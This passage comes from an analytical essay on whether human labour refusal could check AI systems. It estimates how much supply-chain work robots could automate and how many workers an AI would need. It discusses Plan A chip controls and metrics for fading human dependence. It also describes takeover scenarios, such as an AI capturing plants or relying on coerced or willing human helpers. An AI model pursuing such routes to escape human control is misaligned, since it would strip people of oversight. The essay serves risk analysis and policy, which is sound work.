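|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible from a distance | 53% | Software |
| Driving and operating machines | 6% | Sensors and AI control |
| Reading instruments and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, drones |
| Manual work in factories | 17% | Robot arms, wheeled robots |
| Manual work outdoors | 11% | Machines built for rough sites |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | 6% | Partly humanoid robots, easier designs |

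Manual work is about a third of the total. Factories are the easiest places to automate, because engineers can redesign the building and the flow of parts around the machines. Repair is much harder to automate, because breakdowns vary and technicians often have to reach into cramped spaces designed for human arms. Binder was least sure about work done by feel, such as fastening a connector behind a flange, and about threading floppy cables.

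Robots may not need humanlike hands for most of this work. Amputees farm, weld and do construction work with split hooks that have almost no sense of touch. Manufacturers could also build equipment in modules, so that one robot could swap out a broken module and another could repair it on a bench. This works best in new plants. An AI that captured existing plants would get equipment built for human hands, which reduces the advantage of capturing them.

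Binder guessed that if everything had to be automated today, engineers would fail on a few percent of the tasks. He did not grade every construction task, and much of his evidence comes from robots under human remote control, which shows that a robot can physically do a task but not how reliably. He also assumed an AI that could already do almost any remote job. His estimate supports Cotra's view that brains matter more than bodies, but if people still had to do a few percent of the work, that could be enough for them to strike effectively.

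### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra asked whether millions of robots and a few thousand unskilled people, all directed by AI, could sustain an AI population. Lee thought tens of millions of people was more likely, although he later said he didn't know whether the number was millions or hundreds of millions. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect fiber and unjam equipment at a mine in Chile. Even if a robot did 99% of the work at each site, a person would have to be there for the other 1%.

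On these numbers, Lee would be right for quite a long time. If the work takes 30 million people today, which is in line with Cotra's guess, automating 95% to 99% of it would leave 300,000 to 1.5 million people. If 3% of the work proved hard to automate, 900,000 would remain. Machines would have to do 99.97% of the work to bring the number down to 10,000. If production grew twentyfold while machines took over 95% of the work, the AI would still need 30 million people.

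How an AI could get help depends on how many people it needs. Cotra worries most about the point at which that number falls to thousands or hundreds, when a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough. If the workers are spread across many sites, an AI would have to find helpers at every essential one, but the workers would also find it hard to organize a strike together.

### Plan A's chip controls

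Governments could use the same concentrated supply chain without waiting for millions of workers to agree. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) recommends a deal between governments to do this, called Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. In its scenario, the US and China make the deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Under the chip controls described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors to the factories. They would trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centers. The plan's designers estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them. The governments would then move the chips to licensed sites where each country could inspect what the other was computing.

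Given the smuggling estimates, 98.5% looks optimistic. The remaining 1.5% of the world's late-2025 computing power would equal about 225,000 H100s, roughly a third of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China. Smugglers also falsify the sales records that the search would rely on. A joint search by both governments should find more than American enforcement has, but each government might hide some of its own chips.

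Current technology also can't inspect what the chips compute. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that governments enforcing a training pause now would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to catch cheating. Better verification tools would let the data centers reopen. Getting China to sign would also be hard. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

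Even a successful deal would last only so long. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. A hidden project with 1.5% of the chips might catch up after a decade or more, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary academic hardware. Consumer electronics could create another loophole. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says governments might have to cap sales or redesign the chips if production of these devices were on track to double.

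In a LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one commenter preferred to restrict chip supply heavily while letting algorithms improve, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. Another objected that researchers could publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case chip controls would fail even if every fab complied.

Plan A would also speed up the loss of workers' power to refuse. It includes rapid AI-driven growth in closely monitored economic zones, so human labor would matter less each year. Safety would depend more and more on the monitoring and on whether the AI was trustworthy.

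### Signs that refusal is losing its force

Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain and record what people and machines each do. Nobody has done this, but several measurements could show whether the work is shifting from people to machines.

| Measurement | Sign of fading dependence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per fab employee | Output rises while staff numbers fall | Companies may shift work to contractors |
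| Repairs done without people | Robots fix most faults in fabs, data centers and power plants | One fault that only people can fix may stop a plant |
| Humanoid output, price and hours between breakdowns | Millions of cheap, durable robots | Specialized machines could replace people first |
| Time a plant runs after everyone leaves | Hours become months | Stocks of parts and chemicals delay failure |

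TSMC can make roughly 17 million wafers a year, or about 200 per employee. If that rose to 2,000 per employee without the company using more outside contractors, a strike by its staff would be much less effective, provided that ASML and the chemical suppliers had also automated.

Lee would watch humanoids most closely. If their numbers grew rapidly, even with clumsy hands, he would think self-sufficiency might come fairly soon, because owners could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced but few humanoids appeared, he would see that as a sign that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any machine that took over human tasks, and would also track improvements in robot hands. If general-purpose robots stagnated over the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency by that route to take longer.

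Cotra also expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining people are. Operators could reduce that uncertainty by sending everyone home from a data center or power plant for a week and recording what failed. Testing a fab would be more expensive because a stoppage can ruin the wafers in progress, but operators could start with a single production line.
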